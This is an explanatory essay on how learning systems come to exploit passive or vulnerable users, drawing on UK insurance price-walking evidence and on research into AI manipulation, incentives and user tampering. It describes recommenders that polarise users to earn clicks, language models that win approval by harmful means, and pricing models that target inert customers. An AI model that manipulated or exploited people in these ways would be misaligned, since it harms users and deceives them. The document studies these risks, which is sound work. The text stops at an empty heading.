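# Detecting optimisers that learn to profit from user inertia and vulnerability

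## What it means for a system to exploit passivity

Two households insure similar homes with the same company, which expects the same claims from each. One compares prices every year and switches insurer when it finds a better price. The other lets its policy renew, and after a few years pays considerably more for the same cover.

Britain's insurance regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), documented this pattern in *General insurance pricing practices* (2019). Most of the firms it examined raised customers' prices further above cost at successive renewals (price walking), and insurers often aimed the increases at people less likely to switch. A subscription service, a video feed or a companion app can also do better by its own measure by giving worse treatment to people who do not cancel or log off than to those who do. A language model trained on user ratings can learn to single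 out users whose approval it can win by harmful means.

An *optimiser* is any process that keeps changing what it does to raise a measured score. Examples include a pricing model, a recommender system, a language model in training, and a programme of A/B tests, in which a firm shows different versions of a page to different users and keeps the version that scores better. The score is a *proxy reward*, a countable stand-in for what the firm or its users want, such as renewals, hours watched or thumbs-up ratings. A customer who renews because she forgot to cancel adds as much to the count as one who renews because the service is good.

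*Inertia* means staying with a default (renewing, not cancelling, scrolling on) when an attentive person with no switching costs would change. *Vulnerability* means circumstances or traits, lasting or temporary, that make a person easier to harm or steer. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk, which rises with poor health, life events such as new caring responsibilities, low resilience to shocks, and low capability such as poor numeracy. In October 2020, during the pandemic, 53% of UK adults had at least one of these characteristics.

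Passive people and vulnerable people overlap only partly. In the FCA's insurance survey, 12% of home insurance customers renewed automatically without doing any research, compared with 25% of those who were not confident managing money. But only one in three customers who paid high prices showed a characteristic of vulnerability.

*Exploitation* means treating a person worse because they are passive or vulnerable, beyond what cost or risk explains. A usable definition could not be based on public opinion. In the same survey, 87% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for a customer of five years to pay more than a comparable new one, and about 80% thought it fair that people who shop around save money, though both can describe the same price gap.

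### Why people stay put

Inertia has several causes, but they all appear in a firm's records as a renewal. Heiss, Ornaghi and Tonin separated two of them in *Inattention Matters* (2023). Between 2010 and 2015 Southern Water, a utility in the south-east of England, fitted meters wherever it could and moved households to metered bills by default. Households could phone to ask for a cheaper transitional tariff, and the company told each household by letter how much it would save. Most of those who would have gained never phoned, and they lost £121 on average.

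The model in the paper multiplies the probability that a household noticed the offer by the probability that, having noticed it, the household judged the saving worth the trouble. A household learns its own saving only by reading the letter, so the size of the saving can affect whether it phones but not whether it reads the letter. This difference makes it possible to separate inattention from switching costs. About half of the households that would have gained were unaware of the offer. If the model instead assumes that every household read the letter, it needs a median switching cost of about £400 to explain why households didn't respond. Allowing for inattention reduces that to about £100.

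Even £100 is a lot for one telephone call, and procrastination may explain part of that amount. In May 2025, Andre, Heidhues and colleagues (2026, *Procrastination and Competition Failure*) surveyed 3,449 US consumers about the internet, mobile and streaming contracts they planned to switch or cancel within two months. When the researchers followed up in July, the consumers had made 39% of the planned switches. The median fee they would pay an agency to do the task for them was $20 for internet contracts and less for the others, so they did not regard it as costly.

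The paper explains the delay by naive present bias. Suppose switching takes effort worth s today. A person gives everything later than today an extra weight β, below 1, and wrongly believes that she will be free of this bias next time. She compares switching now with switching at the next opportunity, and next time always looks better. She can go on like this while the gain from switching, even as she values it today, is as large as

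s × [β + (1 − β)/(1 − δ)],

where δ is the ordinary discount factor from one opportunity to the next. With β = 1 the bracket equals 1, and she switches as soon as the gain exceeds the effort. With β = 0.53 and δ = 0.99, values that Andre and colleagues take from other research for yearly opportunities, the bracket is about 47.5. She forgoes $950 to put off $20 of effort.

Trust in the provider is harder to classify. Hortacsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2017), in *An Analysis of Consumer Inertia in the Residential Electricity Market*, found that Texan households rarely looked for another supplier and, when they did, still favoured the incumbent for its brand. Such loyalty may be partly a real preference for a familiar name and partly a mistaken belief that a familiar company will quote a fair price, and only the mistaken belief is inertia.

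What helps passive customers depends on why they are passive. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) reports trials with 124,000 savings customers at five UK institutions. Switching took 15 minutes on average and would have earned the average customer £123 in the first year. In one trial, emails and text messages raised switching by four to five percentage points, from a base of 40%. Another trial, described in J-PAL's *The Effectiveness of Financial Disclosure in the United Kingdom*, tested whether making switching easier would help. One group received a letter about better rates, and another also received a pre-filled form and a prepaid envelope. The form raised switching from 3% to 12%. Both groups had the information, so the difference came mostly from the paperwork, although 88% of the people with the form still didn't switch.

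A reminder can help someone who has not noticed, but it does little for someone who knows and finds it hard to leave. Firms can make leaving hard. In most cases the FCA saw, insurers required customers to telephone to cancel auto-renewal, even if they had bought online. Encouragement does not reliably help procrastinators either. *From Intent to Inertia* (Gravert, 2024) reports a Danish experiment on electricity contracts in which between 9% and 36% of people, depending on what the researcher had shown them, planned to switch within three months. Only 3% to 4% did, so the interventions widened the gap between plan and action.

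The dominant friction varies by market. *Switching Costs and Limited Awareness in Retail Electricity Markets* (Dressler and Weiergraeber, 2023) found that Belgian customers would gain more from lower switching costs than from better awareness. *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2021) found that switching costs in US drug insurance particularly affect people who are less able or willing to choose carefully. In the English water data, by contrast, households in less educated areas paid less attention but had lower switching costs. Anyone testing a system for exploitation therefore has to find out separately for each market which friction affects vulnerable people.

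### Who knows, and whether it matters

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that people generally craft by hand the interfaces that make a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. In other cases, a manager may ask only for more profit at renewal, and the pricing model finds that customers who auto-renew will accept a higher price. The FCA found that a few insurers used auto-renewal to predict willingness to pay, and at least one charged auto-renewing customers higher margins as a result (a margin is the amount by which a price is above or below the cost of covering the risk and serving the customer). This can also happen without anyone noticing. Insurers' models used from under 50 to over 400 factors, and a few firms that reviewed theirs changed or dropped some that had unintentionally correlated with vulnerability.

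A test that requires proof of intent will miss most exploitation of passivity. Deliberate design may leave documents that show the intent, but a manager who only asked for profit leaves an instruction that looks innocent. If nobody noticed the exploitation, the only record is in what customers paid.

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes. A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. It has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. *Harm*, on one definition they discuss, means the person would have been better off had the system not acted.

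Intent is harder to establish than harm or an incentive. The proposed criteria include whether the system foresaw the result, which researchers often cannot determine for a language model, and there is no agreed measure of intent. Harm has to be judged against what would have happened otherwise, and choosing that baseline involves a value judgement. Incentives are easier to test. An analyst can draw the training set-up as a causal diagram of the system's decisions, what they affect, and the reward, then look for a path from decision to reward that runs through the person's behaviour. In renewal pricing, the path runs from the quoted price, through whether the customer shops around, to profit. The analyst can also test whether charging passive customers more raises the system's score when risk is held fixed. This requires the objective and the data, but not a theory of the model's intent.

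A system may have an incentive to exploit passivity but too little data, training or capacity to act on it. So a test also has to observe how the system treats people, and do so repeatedly, because a system that is still exploring will sometimes take a harmful action by accident.

The four axes do not fit exploitation exactly. Carroll and colleagues are concerned with systems that change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, but a system can set prices according to customers' passivity without changing anyone's mind. The point about incentives still applies. Even with intent set aside, Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for what their systems do. Laws differ on whether they require intent. In financial markets, manipulation must be intentional to break US rules, but not UK ones.

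### Innocent explanations

Passive customers may be treated differently from active ones simply because they cost more to serve, rather than because they are being exploited. The FCA therefore compared margins instead of prices, taking the premium minus expected claims as a share of the premium. This accounts for differences in risk but not in the expense of running the policy. It can also mislead for a while after a customer's expected claims jump, because some insurers spread the increase over several renewals. The firms largely settled the question by saying that they raised prices at renewal mainly to recover what they had lost on introductory discounts.

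An openly offered introductory discount differs from a hidden penalty. A customer who pays little in the first year and more in the fourth may pay an average margin over the whole relationship, so one year's prices cannot show who lost. Two findings weaken this defence of higher renewal prices in British insurance. When insurers gave a reason for a higher price in renewal letters, it was something like rising costs or tax, never the end of an introductory offer. The FCA's initial analysis also found little sign that less aware customers, who may be more profitable later, had received a better price at the start.

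Andre and colleagues show why competition may not return those later profits to customers as bigger discounts. People who expect to leave give little thought to the price after the offer ends. The researchers asked consumers to choose between two providers of equal quality, one of which charged a third more but gave the first three months free. When customers could cancel at any time, 52% chose the more expensive provider, compared with 12% under a two-year lock-in.

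Some people prefer to stay with their provider. Auto-renewal saves them effort and, as insurers told the FCA, keeps forgetful drivers from going uninsured, which is illegal. Others will pay more for a familiar brand. Home insurance customers who preferred a brand they knew and trusted paid a median margin of 39%, compared with 28% for those who preferred a lower price. The FCA examined which customers paid the highest margins. If customers were knowingly paying to avoid hassle, those with the highest switching costs should have paid the most. They did not, although switching costs are hard to estimate. The customers paying the highest margins were, on average, the least aware of how pricing worked and how their own deal compared.

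That is good evidence that convenience is not the full explanation, but it does not rule out convenience as part of it. Unaware customers paid margins only 6 percentage points higher in home insurance and 1 point higher in motor insurance. Home insurance customers who knew they could get a better deal but thought the saving wasn't worth the hassle paid margins 14 points higher than those who believed they already had one of the cheapest deals.

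### Why complaints come late

People have to see that something is wrong before they can complain, and those who assume that a price rise reflects rising insurance costs see nothing wrong. In the FCA's survey, 35% of home insurance customers and 31% of motor customers made that assumption. The regulator classed 57% of home insurance customers as likely to be unaware of pricing practices, rising to 68% among those with two or more characteristics of vulnerability.

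Many people who do notice a problem do not complain. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) found that only a third of insurance and protection customers who had a problem complained about it. Of the others, 57% saw no point because they thought nothing would happen. They had some reason to think so, since in 65% of cases where customers in this sector complained or tried to, they found the process difficult or could not complete it.

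Inaction is less common across goods and services as a whole. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that UK consumers took no action over 22% of the problems they reported. But people in financial difficulty were more likely than others to have problems, to take no action over them and to suffer the worst consequences. Consumer Scotland reports a similar pattern among people with limiting health conditions. The survey covers only reported problems that had caused people stress, cost them money or taken up their time, so it misses customers who overpay every year without knowing it.

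Complaints come disproportionately from people who notice and act, so an optimiser that has learned to treat those people well will draw few complaints. Adding complaint counts to its score could make things worse, since one easy way to lower the count is to reserve bad treatment for customers who stay silent. When the FCA looked at what insurers' boards and pricing committees were monitoring in 2019, most of it was complaints, claims and customer service feedback.

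## When passivity becomes profitable to a learning system

A pricing system can learn to charge passive customers more even if nobody has given it a rule about loyalty. Before each renewal, it quotes a price based on features such as how long the customer has held the policy and whether they are on auto-renewal. After each renewal decision, it records the profit and adjusts its estimates, so that it more often quotes similar customers the prices that earned most. A video feed learns the same way from recommendations and minutes watched, as does a language model in training from replies and ratings.

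*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals with such loops. Q-learning, one of its simplest methods, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action. Once the system has acted, received a reward r and arrived in a new situation s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

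The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the old estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much later rewards count. The maximum is the highest entry in the table for the new situation. The system usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally it tries one at random. These random trials can reveal that some customers will accept a price nobody at the firm had thought of charging them.

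The loop leads to exploitation when four conditions hold. People must respond differently to worse treatment, so that some leave and others stay. The features must help predict who will stay. The system must be able to treat those people differently, through prices, messages or choice of content. And the harm to them must not reduce the reward through cancellations, refunds or fines. If any condition fails, the system gains nothing by singling out passive people, though it may still treat everyone badly.

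### The retention-ratio rule

Suppose an insurer can offer renewal at a margin m1 or at a higher margin m2, and that fractions r1 and r2 of customers stay. A customer who leaves brings in nothing, so the average profit per customer due for renewal is the margin times the fraction who stay. The higher margin pays when r2 × m2 is greater than r1 × m1, which is the same as

r2/r1 > m1/m2.

Here is an invented example with margins of £20 and £80.

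| | Stay at £20 | Profit per customer | Stay at £80 | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive customers | 95% | £19.00 | 92% | £73.60 |
| Shoppers | 90% | £18.00 | 15% | £12.00 |

The higher price quadruples the margin, so it is more profitable as long as the insurer keeps more than a quarter of the customers it would have kept at the lower price. Measured against that baseline, it keeps 97% of passive customers but only 17% of shoppers. A system that maximises profit will therefore charge passive customers £80 and shoppers £20. It can learn to do this without any concept of loyalty, given a feature that correlates with staying and enough trials of both prices.

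The feature can be quite inaccurate. The higher margin gains £54.60 on each passive customer and loses £6.00 on each shopper, so it is more profitable for any group in which more than about 10% are passive. Shoppers who resemble passive customers will also get the high price. If the insurer had to choose one of the two margins for everybody, it would choose £80 once more than about 10% of its customers were passive, so the shoppers in this example benefit from a system that can tell the groups apart.

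A cost would reverse the result only if it exceeded the same £54.60 per passive customer. A £500 fine with a one in ten chance of detection averages £50, which isn't enough.

### Short and long horizons

The rule above counts a single renewal. Suppose instead that the system counts all future renewals without discounting, and that the same fraction of customers stays each year. The expected total is then m × (r + r² + r³ + …), or m × r/(1 − r), and the higher margin pays when

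[r2/(1 − r2)] / [r1/(1 − r1)] > m1/m2.

The calculation now uses the odds of staying instead of the fraction who stay, so departures count for more. Take another invented group, of whom 90% stay at a margin of £20 and 70% at £30. The increase raises profit per customer from £18 to £21 over one renewal, but cuts it from £180 to £70 over all renewals. A system scored only on the next renewal would raise the price and drive these people away over the following years, leaving the firm with less profit overall.

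Lengthening the horizon corrects that mistake and protects customers who would eventually leave, but not those who would hardly ever leave, like the passive customers in the first example. Over all renewals, each of these passive customers brings in £920 at the higher margin and £380 at the lower one, so overcharging them stays just as profitable.

A long horizon also creates a new danger, because it gives the system time to change people. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but a sufficiently capable one that optimises over many steps could shift the user gradually. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally defines the incentive to do so. The definition compares how a person's wants would develop under the system with how they would develop if the system did nothing. The incentive exists if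 every policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) that achieves the best possible score changes that development. The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so it would include a feed that could reach its best score only by getting people interested in chess.

### Finding the incentive on a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out exactly what an analyst can conclude from a path between a system's decision and its reward in a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram's nodes are decisions, utilities (what the system maximises) and everything else that matters. Arrows show what affects what, and arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it decides.

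Suppose a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its decision affects its expected utility through that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a causal diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. Here, one such chain runs through the user's opinions. The recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably.

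A second concept in the paper, the *response incentive*, fits renewal pricing better. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, so an accurate predictor that takes the school as an input will respond to race even if race is not an input. Gender doesn't affect grades in this example, so the predictor has no incentive to respond to it. Passivity can affect a renewal price the way race affects the predicted grade. It influences both whether a customer is on auto-renewal and whether they stay after a price rise, so a system that takes auto-renewal status as an input can earn more by responding to the passivity behind it.

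The diagram can be used to find a remedy for each case. In the university example, withholding the school removes the incentive to respond to race. An insurer could likewise withhold the auto-renewal flag, but that works only if no other input reveals which customers are passive, and some insurers' models have hundreds of inputs. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing actual clicks in the reward with the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's mind would not increase the reward.

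Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that this remedy requires a detailed model of what a user likes and how those likes would change naturally. A user who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations that suit their old tastes. Separating natural change from change caused by the feed is an unsolved problem.

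Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. An analyst has to know the causal relationships already, and a path does not show how strong an incentive is. A path also does not mean that anything is wrong. For example, an insurer that offers a fair discount to win a customer back affects its profit through that customer's decision.

### Systems that change who their users are

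An optimiser can raise its score by getting better at its task or by changing the people it deals with so that the task becomes easier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause it by altering individual users' interests or by driving some kinds of user away.

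The invented insurer can also make its own customer base more passive. If it starts with equal numbers of passive customers and shoppers and charges them all £80, it keeps 92% of the passive customers and 15% of the shoppers, so after one renewal 86% of the remaining customers are passive. A model trained on these customers will correctly predict that price rises lose very little business.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether developers can avoid the problem by training a system to count only its immediate reward. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the system plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the system half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. A system that counts only the current round should always defect, and ordinary learners did.

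The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, yet large populations often learned to cooperate. One reason is that a learner that had cooperated in earlier rounds was in a better position at selection, so it was more likely to be copied.

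Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating in three of five runs. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its data overstate the value of cooperating.

This matters for firms because they often have an outer selection loop of their own. A team may train a recommender on immediate clicks and then, every quarter, keep whichever version has the best retention figures. This selection favours long-term results even though the training doesn't, so an auditor who reads only the training objective will miss that incentive.

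Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender and scored it on how accurately it predicted clicks. In their simulation, users came back more often if the top article interested them, and seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic. Some shift was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether selection would add to it. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, selection improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users sooner. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a weak prototype may pass a test that a better version would fail.

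The researchers tried to prevent this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, with some exceptions in small populations, but did not work well in the news simulation.

### User tampering

In the news simulation, some of the shift in users' preferences was a by-product of showing them articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that changes users to earn later reward, which they call *user tampering*. They say a system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have taught it to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

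Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this greatly simplified rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

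The Q-learning system settled on a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses showed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing articles to users who were now more partisan and clicked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, articles that matched their preferences. It used the same three phases with users it had not encountered in training.

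This is the same loop as in the pricing example, except that the system has to find out who is susceptible by trial and error. It treated people differently depending on whether they could be changed, and the reward did not measure the polarisation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a simple comparison policy, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. This policy earned a similar reward without deliberately polarising anyone, but the learner still developed the tampering strategy every time they retrained it. So even a developer who knows that a harmless policy would do about as well can't assume that training will produce it.

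The experiment shows that a learner will exploit such an effect where one exists. It does not show how strong these effects are in real feeds, because the researchers built the polarisation into their simulated users. They also used a basic form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually, a guarantee that industrial systems lack.

### Learners that set prices

Researchers had applied this kind of learning to loyal customers well before the current concern about AI. In *Learning dynamic prices in electronic retail markets with customer segmentation*, Raju, Narahari and Ravikumar (2006) modelled an online monopolist selling to "captives", who were mature, loyal customers, and "shoppers", who were more sensitive to price and responded to promotions. The seller used Q-learning to find the most profitable prices over time, and could set volume discounts for shoppers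 the same way. The paper treated this as an engineering problem in retail.

Buchali (2021), in *Price Discrimination with Inequity-Averse Consumers*, gave a learning monopolist two groups of customers and eleven possible prices between 0 and 1. In each of 100 runs, the system quoted 100,000 prices. By the end, it charged the less price-sensitive group 0.636 on average and the other group 0.204, close to the theoretical profit-maximising prices of 0.656 and 0.228. The retention-ratio rule explains why the two groups' prices differ. Moving from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the price, so it is profitable if more than a third of buyers remain. Under Buchali's formula for customer behaviour, about 98% of the less price-sensitive group accept a price of 0.6, compared with less than 1% of the other group.

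Buchali then made customers dislike unequal prices, so that a bigger gap between the groups made everyone less willing to buy. This weakens the fourth condition, since some of the harm now affects the reward. The price for the first group fell to 0.599, while the price for the second did not change. This modest penalty for unfairness reduced revenue by only about 0.3%, but it also removed less than a tenth of the gap. The penalty also requires customers to know what others are paying, and passive customers are the least likely to know.

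These studies are more informative about pricing than about detection. Buchali sorted the customers into groups in advance, so the system never had to identify the price-insensitive ones. Both papers also assume a single seller.

A learner can find such differences among real customers. Liu, in *Dynamic Coupon Targeting Using Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on data from about a million users of Taobao Live, a Chinese livestream shopping platform that had been giving out coupons at random. The learned policy raised the value of sales by 63%, roughly twice the effect of policies that ignored how a coupon changes later behaviour. It also gave smaller discounts to people watching more attractive hosts, who needed less persuasion, though nobody had programmed that difference into it.

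If inertia makes people who buy once more likely to buy again, the best strategy is to start with a large discount and then reduce it, much as insurers do. The Taobao policy instead started with small discounts and increased them, because customers who got a good deal early on came to expect one and were reluctant to pay more later. An optimiser follows whichever effect is stronger in its data, so an auditor cannot assume that exploitation will always involve prices that rise over time. Liu measured revenue and did not examine whether any customers ended up worse off.

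### When better data harms customers

Personal data can also help the people it describes, by leading them to products that suit them. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) sets out when it helps and when it doesn't. In the model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a time, each of high or low quality, and the user learns about quality only from experience. Some low-quality products are "glossy", which means that for a while they show no sign of being bad. This can be because they look appealing or because their costs come later, as with some credit cards and subscriptions.

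Before AI, neither the platform nor its users know which products are glossy, but AI lets the platform tell from the behaviour of similar users. The users in the model are rational except that they do not realise the platform has this information, so they draw no conclusions from what it offers them.

The information lets the platform steer users towards better products, but it also lets it push bad products whose faults will stay hidden. Which effect wins depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off at a rate ρ, it lasts 1/ρ on average. When ρ is large, users soon discover the faults, so manipulation earns little and both users and the platform gain from the data. When ρ is small, the platform's profits still rise, but users end up worse off than they were without AI. A wider choice of products then makes things worse for users, because the platform has more glossy items to pick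 from.

The gloss lasts as long as harm takes to affect the reward. Customers notice a faulty kettle within days, but they can go years without noticing a forgotten subscription or a premium that rises slightly every year. By this model, such products are therefore among those for which better data is most likely to hurt customers.

In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) argue that algorithms generally benefit people who are well informed and free of behavioural biases, but can seriously harm people who are not. Those people may buy something of little or no value, such as a subscription they never use, or pay too much for something worth having, such as an insurance renewal at an inflated price. The remedies differ because the first customer needs a way out of the contract and the second needs a lower price.

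None of this justifies banning personalisation outright, and Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) accept in *Algorithmic Harm* that a ban would have costs of its own. Buchali cites an experiment by Dubé and Misra at an online recruiting company in which more than 60% of customers got a personalised price below the best uniform price, although customers as a whole were slightly worse off. The average loss can therefore be small even when a minority pays much more.

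### Whether competition gives the money back

Economists' standard reply to the retention-ratio rule generalises the insurers' defence of introductory discounts. They argue that if customers become profitable after joining, firms will compete to sign them up by cutting opening prices until the discounts offset the later profit, so customers as a group lose nothing.

Suppose, in the invented example, that half of all new customers are passive, that insurers cannot tell them apart at the start, and that competition forces each insurer to give every new customer a discount equal to what it expects to earn per customer at the first renewal. That discount is £45.80, the average of £73.60 and £18.00. A year later the passive customers pay an average of £73.60 each and the shoppers £18.00, which leaves the passive customers £27.80 worse off and the shoppers £27.80 better off. The insurer makes no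 extra profit, and the shoppers' gain comes from the passive customers.

The reply holds for passive people only if insurers can recognise them at the start and have to compete for them in particular. Each would then get a £73.60 discount and break even. The FCA's evidence on opening prices shows little sign of this in British insurance.

Even that would do nothing for people who joined before the firm began to raise its renewal prices, since they never had the discount, while people who shop around can get a new discount every time they switch. A free video feed can't cut its opening price. It can compete for new users by being better, but they will judge it by their first few days, and a service that is pleasant at first and hard to stop using later will do well on that measure.

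## How insurers came to charge loyal customers more

For years, British home and motor insurers did roughly what the insurer in these invented examples does. The FCA collected policy records for 2014 to 2018 from 24 insurers and intermediaries, nearly 7 million for home insurance and 10 million for motor, and asked the firms how they set their prices. Only one firm in the sample applied the same margin to all its business. The rest varied it between customers or groups of customers who cost the same to insure.

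### How a price was built

To set a price, an insurer first estimated the cost of claims from facts such as the policyholder's age or whether the house had a smoke detector. It added the expense of finding the customer and running the policy. Then it added or subtracted a margin, typically using a separate set of models. Where a broker, bank or retailer sold the policy, the insurer sometimes supplied a net price and let the seller decide how much to add.

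The FCA calls this last step *margin optimisation*. A firm picks a goal, such as more profit, more customers or better retention, and adjusts each customer's margin to meet it. Most firms in the sample did this by predicting customers' behaviour. A *conversion model* estimates how many of the people who receive a quote will buy at each price, and a retention model does the same for renewals. Other models predict who will buy add-ons such as legal cover, or pay in instalments with interest. Firms told the FCA they were likely to charge less for the main policy if they expected the customer to buy an add-on.

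A *lifetime value model* combines these predictions to estimate the income a firm can expect from a customer over the years they are likely to stay, minus the costs. The firm can then work out how big a loss it can afford in the first year. In another invented example, cover costs £200 a year to provide. The insurer charges £140 in the first year, then £230, £260 and finally £280. At each renewal, 95% of passive customers and half of shoppers stay.

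| Year | Margin | Expected from a passive customer | Expected from a shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −£60 | −£60.00 | −£60.00 |
| 2 | £30 | £28.50 | £15.00 |
| 3 | £60 | £54.15 | £15.00 |
| 4 | £80 | £68.59 | £10.00 |
| 5 | £80 | £65.16 | £5.00 |
| Total | | £156.40 | −£15.00 |

The insurer loses money on customers who shop around, but it recovers the cost of the discount if about one new customer in eleven is passive. It earns more if its retention model can identify the passive customers at renewal and raise their prices faster.

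Such predictions go out of date as rivals change their prices. Firms therefore tested prices continually, making small changes and measuring the effect on sales and renewals. They used the results to update the conversion and retention models.

The models could use hundreds of factors. Firms also used some of these to estimate risk, but others had no obvious connection with whether a house would burn down or flood. They included the customer's occupation, where they shopped and what else they bought, their browser type, the time of day and month when they bought the policy, and their history of credit searches. Firms also used what they learned about customers after they joined, which could raise or lower the renewal price. Customers might not know that any of this affected what they paid.

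### Who paid high prices

Insurers earned higher margins on customers who had stayed longer. After controlling for other characteristics such as age and auto-renewal, the FCA found that a motor customer of more than ten years would pay a margin about 25 percentage points higher than a new customer. In home insurance the difference was 32 points. For the average customer, most of the increase came in the first five renewals, and margins rose only slightly each year after that.

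The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. The technical annex to its *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study* (2019) explains what counted as high. A motor policy that costs £100 and has expected claims of £76 has the average motor margin of 24%. For the same risk, the FCA classed a premium of £150, 50% above the average, as high and one of £200 as very high. Those premiums give margins of 49% and 62%.

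By this measure, prices were high or very high for 8% of motor policies, 20% of combined buildings and contents policies, 24% of buildings-only policies and 37% of contents-only policies. That comes to about 1.9 million motor policies and 4.2 million home policies. These figures count policies, not people, so someone who overpaid for both car and home insurance is counted twice.

The FCA then estimated that, at the average margin for their risk, these customers would have saved £750 million on home insurance (roughly £180 per policy) and over £500 million on motor insurance (roughly £260 per policy). Its headline figure of £1.2 billion comes from these savings. That figure measures how unevenly customers shared the industry's costs and profits, and does not show that insurers made £1.2 billion too much. If every customer had paid the average margin, firms would have taken in about the same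 total, and people with cheap deals would have paid more.

About a quarter of the home insurance customers who paid high prices, and nearly half of the motor customers, had been with their provider for less than four years. Margins also varied widely among customers who had stayed equally long. Adding a fixed percentage at each renewal would not produce this pattern on its own.

The FCA based its finding that one in three high payers showed a sign of vulnerability on a survey of customers of 18 insurers, which it matched to the firms' records of what those customers had paid. More than half of all UK adults showed such a sign in 2020, so the proportion alone is weak evidence that vulnerable customers were more likely to pay high prices. None of the FCA's four kinds of vulnerability was consistently more common among people paying high margins. Customers with these kinds of vulnerability did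 pay higher margins on average, but the FCA could not rule out that something else about them was the cause.

Other evidence on vulnerability is mixed. Among customers with combined home cover, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. People officially classed as living in "hard-pressed communities" made up 14% of contents-only customers below the high-price threshold and 20% of those paying very high prices. In motor insurance, their share was slightly lower among the highest payers. An earlier FCA review of home insurance had found that unemployed renters and people with low credit scores tended to pay lower margins, because they were likely to shop around. The evidence that insurers profited from passivity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they profited from vulnerability itself.

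### What firms chose and what their models learned

That earlier review, the FCA's *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), covered 18 firms and drew on more than 100 meetings with pricing staff. Firms often sold new policies for as much as 30% less than they cost to provide. They generally planned to break even after two to three years by raising premiums sharply in the second and third years. People set that plan, the size of the opening discount and the target margin.

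Some price walking involved no learning. Insurers tended to know little about customers on policies they no longer sold, so they might raise all of those customers' prices by the same amount every year.

The models helped insurers decide which customers to charge more. A person can decide that renewals should cost more, but could hardly work out from hundreds of factors which customers would accept the increase. The FCA's data suggests that the models were good at this. Customers paying high margins were 3% *more* likely to renew than other customers, though other things being equal they should have been more inclined to leave. The natural explanation is that firms had identified the people who would stay and charged them more. As these people came to make up a larger share of long-standing customers, the average margin for long tenure rose further.

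Firms chose to charge more at renewal and largely used models to decide which customers to target. They may not have wished to harm passive customers. Three of the 18 firms had no documented pricing strategy and worked only from their business plans. Many others seemed to base pricing decisions mainly on financial objectives, with little or no explicit thought for the effect on customers. Some firms listed that effect on their price approval forms, but the staff who ran the models and filled in the forms did not know it was a factor.

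Firms could also restrain their models when they wanted to. By 2019 most capped margins or commissions in some way. Most had also added limits to protect customers who might be vulnerable, such as switching off optimisation above a certain age or capping the length of tenure a model could use. Some firms with many long-standing customers were reducing high margins, but usually over several renewals, so people who had overpaid for years kept overpaying for a while.

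### The discount defence

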